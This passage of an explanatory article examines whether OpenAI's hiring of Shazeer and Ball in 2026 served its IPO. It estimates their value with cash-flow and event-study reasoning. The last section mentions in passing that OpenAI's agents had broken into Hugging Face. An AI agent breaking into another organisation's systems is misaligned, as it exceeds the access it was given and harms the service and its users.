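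Slow growth is more dangerous for OpenAI because its long-term contracts require it to pay for computing power even if revenue falls short. The company has committed about $600 billion to computing power through 2030, when it hopes to have $280 billion in annual revenue, according to The Next Web. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said that without faster growth the contracts would become "the most expensive fixed-cost bet in technology history", City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* reported.

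By most standards OpenAI was still growing extremely fast. In August, You and Bye of the research group Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. On 2 December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. A company spokesman also pointed to its advertising business and to new opportunities in cybersecurity. But advertising was bringing in about $3 billion a year, only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue.

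Shazeer's work could ease some of these concerns, since more efficient models would lower OpenAI's costs and better ones might persuade customers to spend more. But GPT-6.2 probably came too soon to use a new architecture of his. The hire gave investors, who were worried about current sales, a reason to be hopeful about later models.

Ball could do even less about the concerns reported that autumn. They were not mainly about regulation, and a policy team cannot reduce the price of computing power or make a chatbot more popular.

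### Did OpenAI hire them for the IPO?

The timing is the best evidence that the hires helped OpenAI towards a listing. Senior appointments usually take weeks or months to arrange, so OpenAI was probably negotiating with both men while it still hoped to list in the autumn. This is partly why some commentators think OpenAI paired the announcements deliberately.

Neither man's announcement mentioned an IPO, but this is weak evidence against the theory. US securities law limits what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares, to stop it from stirring up demand before investors can read the prospectus. OpenAI published its June notice under Rule 135, which permits only a bare announcement of a planned offering. Companies can still publish ordinary business news, including appointments, but a post that linked a famous researcher to the share sale could have caused legal trouble. OpenAI's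 lawyers would have advised against one whatever the reason for the hire.

The two men's histories are slightly stronger evidence. Altman had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years, since before there was any plan for an IPO, though he might have offered better terms in 2026 because a listing was near. Ball had been thinking about joining a lab for months, which explains why he accepted but not why OpenAI asked him.

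Neither man was well suited to helping with an IPO in the autumn of 2026. Shazeer's designs could hardly have reached a major model by then. Ball was to work on long-term questions about institutions, and he had insisted on the right to criticise the company in public, which would be awkward during a share sale. Friar was reportedly worried about financial disclosure, and accountants, lawyers and people with experience of running public companies would have helped with that.

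When OpenAI argued in September that it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, it cited demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone may have praised Shazeer in a private meeting, but the reported case for the valuation was based on products that customers were already using.

The theory is hard to refute completely, since almost anything a company does before an IPO might help it sell shares. It is a serious claim only if OpenAI would not have hired the two men without the prospect of an IPO. There is no evidence of that, and both had skills OpenAI could use as a private company, so the IPO was probably one consideration at most.

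### How a new employee can affect a company's value

Investors value a company by estimating the cash it will produce in future and counting distant or uncertain cash for less. In its simplest form the calculation is:

value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + C₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here C₁ is the cash the company is expected to produce next year, C₂ is the cash expected the year after, and r is the return investors demand for waiting and taking the risk. A new employee can change the expected cash or the risk.

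Shazeer's most direct effect would be on costs. If he found a design that saved OpenAI $500 million a year, and rivals took two years to match it, the saving would be worth about $870 million today at a 10% discount rate. That would justify a very large salary, but it is only 0.07% of $1.25 trillion.

Shazeer's effect on the quality of OpenAI's models could be worth far more. Suppose investors think OpenAI will eventually be worth $3 trillion if it leads the industry and $1 trillion if it doesn't. If they believe Shazeer raises its chance of leading by one percentage point, he adds $20 billion to their estimate of its value. Nobody can measure such a small change in the odds, so an investor who admires his papers could value him billions of dollars higher than one who doubts that any individual matters, without either making an obvious mistake.

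Ball might reduce regulatory risk. If a government order to withdraw a model would cost OpenAI $10 billion, and his advice lowered the chance of such an order from 10% to 9%, the advice would be worth $100 million. But he could also increase the risk if his personal opinions create political problems for OpenAI, as his quarrel with a Pentagon official in July showed they could.

A company that depends on a few famous people is also a riskier investment, because they can leave. Prospectuses usually warn about this. Hiring Shazeer made OpenAI less dependent on its existing researchers, but he had just left Google after less than two years. Investors who paid extra for OpenAI shares because of him would risk his leaving OpenAI too.

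Finally, well-known researchers are expensive, and labs pay them largely in shares. If OpenAI gave someone $1 billion of shares over four years, it would record an expense of about $250 million a year but pay no cash. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because their stake in OpenAI would shrink by about 0.08% at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The quarterly expense would be about half a percent of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss, so even an award this large would have made little difference to the losses that worried investors.

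### Measuring the effect with share prices

Economists often estimate the value of a piece of news with an event study. They estimate how much a company's share price would have moved that day given the movement of the whole market, and treat the difference between that and the actual move as the effect of the news. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is the obvious company to study here because its shares trade publicly and it lost Shazeer.

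The news broke at 8:09 p.m. New York time on 17 June, about four hours after the US stock market's regular close. Thursday 18 June was therefore the first day on which most investors could react. An economist would first use several months of earlier prices to estimate how Alphabet's shares usually move with the market, and then calculate:

abnormal return = Alphabet's return − (α + β × the market's return)

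The number β measures how strongly Alphabet responds to the market, and α is its average daily return when the market does not move.

In an invented example, α is zero, β is 1.1, and on 18 June the market falls by 1% and Alphabet falls by 2%. The market's fall accounts for 1.1 percentage points of Alphabet's fall, which leaves an abnormal return of −0.9%. If Alphabet were worth $4 trillion, that would be a loss of $36 billion, more than 13 times the price of the 2024 deal. A journalist could then report that Shazeer's departure had cost Google $36 billion.

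The headline would be wrong, or at least unjustified. Alphabet's shares also move for reasons unrelated to the market or Shazeer. If these other movements have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, a gap of 0.9% or more in either direction occurs on more than half of all days. The abnormal return would have to be about 3%, or roughly $120 billion, to stand out clearly from ordinary variation. If Shazeer's departure cost Google $2.7 billion, it would have moved the shares by less than 0.07%, which is too little for any single-day event study to detect.

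Looking at more days would not help much. US exchanges were closed on Friday 19 June for Juneteenth, and John Jumper announced that day that he too was leaving Google, so any market reaction on Monday 22 June would reflect both departures. Even a perfect estimate would measure what Google lost, which may be quite different from what OpenAI gained.

OpenAI has no daily share price, so nobody can run the same test on it directly. SoftBank is a possible substitute because it owns a large stake in OpenAI and its shares trade in Tokyo, where the market had opened nine minutes before the news of Shazeer's move. Its shares respond to important news about OpenAI, falling by nearly 12% in April after the report of missed targets and by as much as 13% in June after the reports of a delayed IPO.

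A single hire would have to be extraordinarily valuable to have a visible effect on SoftBank's share price. SoftBank expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October. If Shazeer had made OpenAI 1% more valuable, that stake would have gained about $650 million. That would add about 0.3% to the value of a company worth, say, $200 billion, which is too little to notice in shares that can fall 13% in a day.

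OpenAI's funding rounds valued the company only in March and November. Between those rounds, it hired Shazeer and Ball, released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, increased its sales, and had to explain why its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's valuation offers a rough comparison because it reflects many of the same market changes. Anthropic's valuation rose by about 55% between its filing and its IPO, while OpenAI's rose by 47% between the two rounds. Anthropic's faster growth could easily explain the difference, but the figures give no sign that investors paid more for OpenAI because of the hires.
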